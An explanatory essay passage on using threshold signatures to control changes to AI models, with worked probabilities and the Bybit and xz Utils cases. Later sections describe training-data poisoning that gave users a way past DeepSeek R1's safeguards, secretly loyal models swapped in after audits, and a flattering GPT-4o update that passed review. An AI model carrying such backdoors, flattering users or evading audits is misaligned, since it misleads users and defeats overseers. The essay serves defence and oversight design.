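A single key can also be divided among several holders, by a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the key is the number 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it, the key's owner draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and gives each holder a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two holders can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis, but one holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any number. (Practical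 versions use a special arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key, and a curve instead of a line when recovery takes more than two holders.) Whoever reassembles the key has all of it, so newer methods let the holders sign jointly without combining their pieces.

To see how much a threshold helps, let *p* be the probability that an attacker controls any one holder, and assume for now that the holders are independent. The probability that he controls one particular group of *i* holders and none of the other *n* − *i* is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(*n*, *i*) possible groups of that size, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. He succeeds if he controls at least *k* holders, so:

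P(unauthorised change) = the sum, from i = k to n, of C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With *p* = 0.05 and a 3-of-5 scheme, the three terms are:

- exactly three holders: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.001128
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.000030
- all five: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

They add up to about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The attacker's chance is some 43 times smaller.

A threshold could also lock out the rightful holders, who may be ill, travelling or unable to find their keys. A 3-of-5 scheme locks when three or more holders are unreachable. If each is unreachable with probability 0.10, the same formula gives about a 0.9% chance of a lockout, compared with 10% for a single key and 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) if all five must sign. A lockout is dangerous if the model in service is giving harmful advice and nobody can approve the correction.

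The last column of the table adds a 1% chance of a common cause, a single event that lets the attacker compromise every holder at once. For 3-of-5, the total probability becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%.

| Signatures needed | Unauthorised change | Lockout | Unauthorised change with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% | 6.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 3.2% |
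| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 1.0% |

If the holders are independent, 3-of-5 has a lower risk of both compromise and lockout than a single key, which is unusual for a security measure. If a common cause can compromise all the holders at once, extra signatures help little. Requiring five signatures instead of three reduces the risk of compromise only from 1.1% to 1.0%, while the chance of a lockout rises from under 1% to 41%. Making the holders more independent would help far more. Five employees of one company share an employer, an office network and probably a brand of laptop, so the 1% assumed for a common cause may be too low for them.

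The right threshold also depends on the action. The owners of the housing app could require three signatures to change the model and only two to switch it off. With the same figures, the chance that nobody could stop a dangerous model would be about 0.05%, but the chance of a malicious shutdown would be 2.3%. That second risk is probably acceptable because users would notice a shutdown and could go elsewhere.

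Of the systems above, Apple's requirement of two independent vendors comes closest to a threshold rule. If each vendor had a 5% chance of failing, and they failed independently, both would fail 0.25% of the time. But the requirement applies to the evidence about the machines, while Apple alone approves the software.

A signature threshold also depends on the program that enforces it. A host could replace a program that requires three signatures with one that requires none, and users would discover this only if attestation covered the program that checks signatures.

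### The Bybit theft

Cryptocurrency companies have used threshold schemes for years, with large sums at stake. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. The wallet needed several people's approval, and the thieves stole none of the signers' keys. The FBI blamed North Korea.

The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet, and from there altered the web page where Bybit's staff prepared transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the signers' devices signed an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. All the signatures were genuine, including that of Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou.

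The web page was a common cause in the arithmetic above. The signers had separate keys, but they all relied on the same display. Adding more signers would have changed little, since they would have seen the same page. Reading the transaction on a second device that didn't take its information from Safe might have helped.

People approving an AI model would be in a worse position than Bybit's staff, because a careful signer can read a transfer's amount and recipient but can't tell what a model does by reading a file of billions of numbers. Each key-holder can recalculate the file's hash on her own computer to confirm that everyone is signing the same file, which would prevent a simple swap. But she needs test results to learn what the model does, and if all five holders read one dashboard that the developer's staff prepared, whoever edits it has a good chance of getting five signatures. OpenAI's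 flattering GPT-4o update passed its review in much the same way, though without an attacker, because everyone saw the wrong measurements.

### The xz Utils backdoor

In Bybit's case honest key-holders approved something they didn't understand, but a patient attacker can also become a key-holder. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz Utils, a free file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. Other accounts, which many investigators think belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share the work. He did, and Jia Tan gained the right to publish new versions.

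Two versions of xz released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let its makers into other people's computers through a common remote-login program. Jia Tan signed both with his own valid key. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March. By then the altered versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux. Luck helped the defenders a lot, as it did when a freezing laptop exposed the LiteLLM attack.

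Both versions would have passed a signature check, since an authorised maintainer had signed them. Logging might have helped somewhat more, because part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, and an automatic comparison of the two could have raised an alarm.

If a second signature had been required, it would have been Collin's. He might have caught the backdoor, but he was overworked, he had seen more than two years of good contributions, and much of the code was disguised as test data. It is hard to be confident that he would have refused to sign.

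The case also weakens the assumption that *p* is a fixed 5%. For a holder who joined in order to betray the project, it is 100%. If one of five holders is such a person, the attacker needs only two of the other four, and the chance of an unauthorised change under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to about 1.4%, still below the 5% for a single key. If two of the five are impostors, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which is worse than a single key. Any organisation that recruits key-holders because they are helpful and willing should expect some applicants to build trust patiently, as Jia Tan did, in order to betray it.

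### Whether the approved version is sound

All of these checks compare a running system with a version somebody approved, so they can't show whether that version deserved approval. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train R1. Training on that text gave users a way to get past R1's safeguards. Even if DeepSeek had signed R1, entered it in a public log and served it only from attested machines, every check would have confirmed that users were getting the real R1, which contained the planted weakness.

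The checks would still make an attacker's work harder. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note, says that the leading AI companies probably do not reliably stop someone from swapping a widely used model for another. If so, the easiest way to deploy a secretly loyal model is to let an honest model pass the audits and then replace it. Attestation of the weights and the prompt would close that route, at least against people who can't approve releases. The attacker would then have to corrupt the training, which auditors would have a chance to detect before release.

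To improve that chance, Forethought wants companies to record all their training data in a form nobody can secretly edit. Hashes and logs suit this well. A complete record would stop an attacker from adding unrecorded documents, and auditors could search it after finding something odd in the finished model. Because the record wouldn't show which documents are harmful, Forethought also proposes contests in which one team poisons a model and another tries to find or remove the damage. It suggests keeping some details of a company's audits secret so that attackers can't practise against them. Banerjee and Aarne would also monitor models in use and block suspicious actions, because they assume no audit will ever give certainty.

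### Who chooses the key-holders

Suppose the original owners of the housing app had set up a 3-of-5 scheme before the property company bought the firm. If the new owner can appoint all five holders, the scheme constrains it no more than a two-person rule would. If it can appoint only two, it needs the cooperation of one of the other three, which it might be able to get with a bribe.

The app's makers could give the other keys to outsiders, such as an auditor, a university and a tenants' union. They would also have to require at least as many signatures to change the list of holders as to change the system. Otherwise the new owner would replace the list first. Placing the holders in different countries would help against a government that could order all of them to sign, though it would slow urgent corrections.

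Such an arrangement would constrain a new owner, but it would also create a group that is hard to remove. Holders who can choose their own successors could block a correction that users want, or trade their signatures for favours. Someone needs the power to dismiss them, but whoever holds that power could use it to capture the scheme. A court might be the least bad choice, since it must give public reasons and the losing side can appeal, but the disagreement between the two American courts over Anthropic suggests its rulings would be hard to predict.
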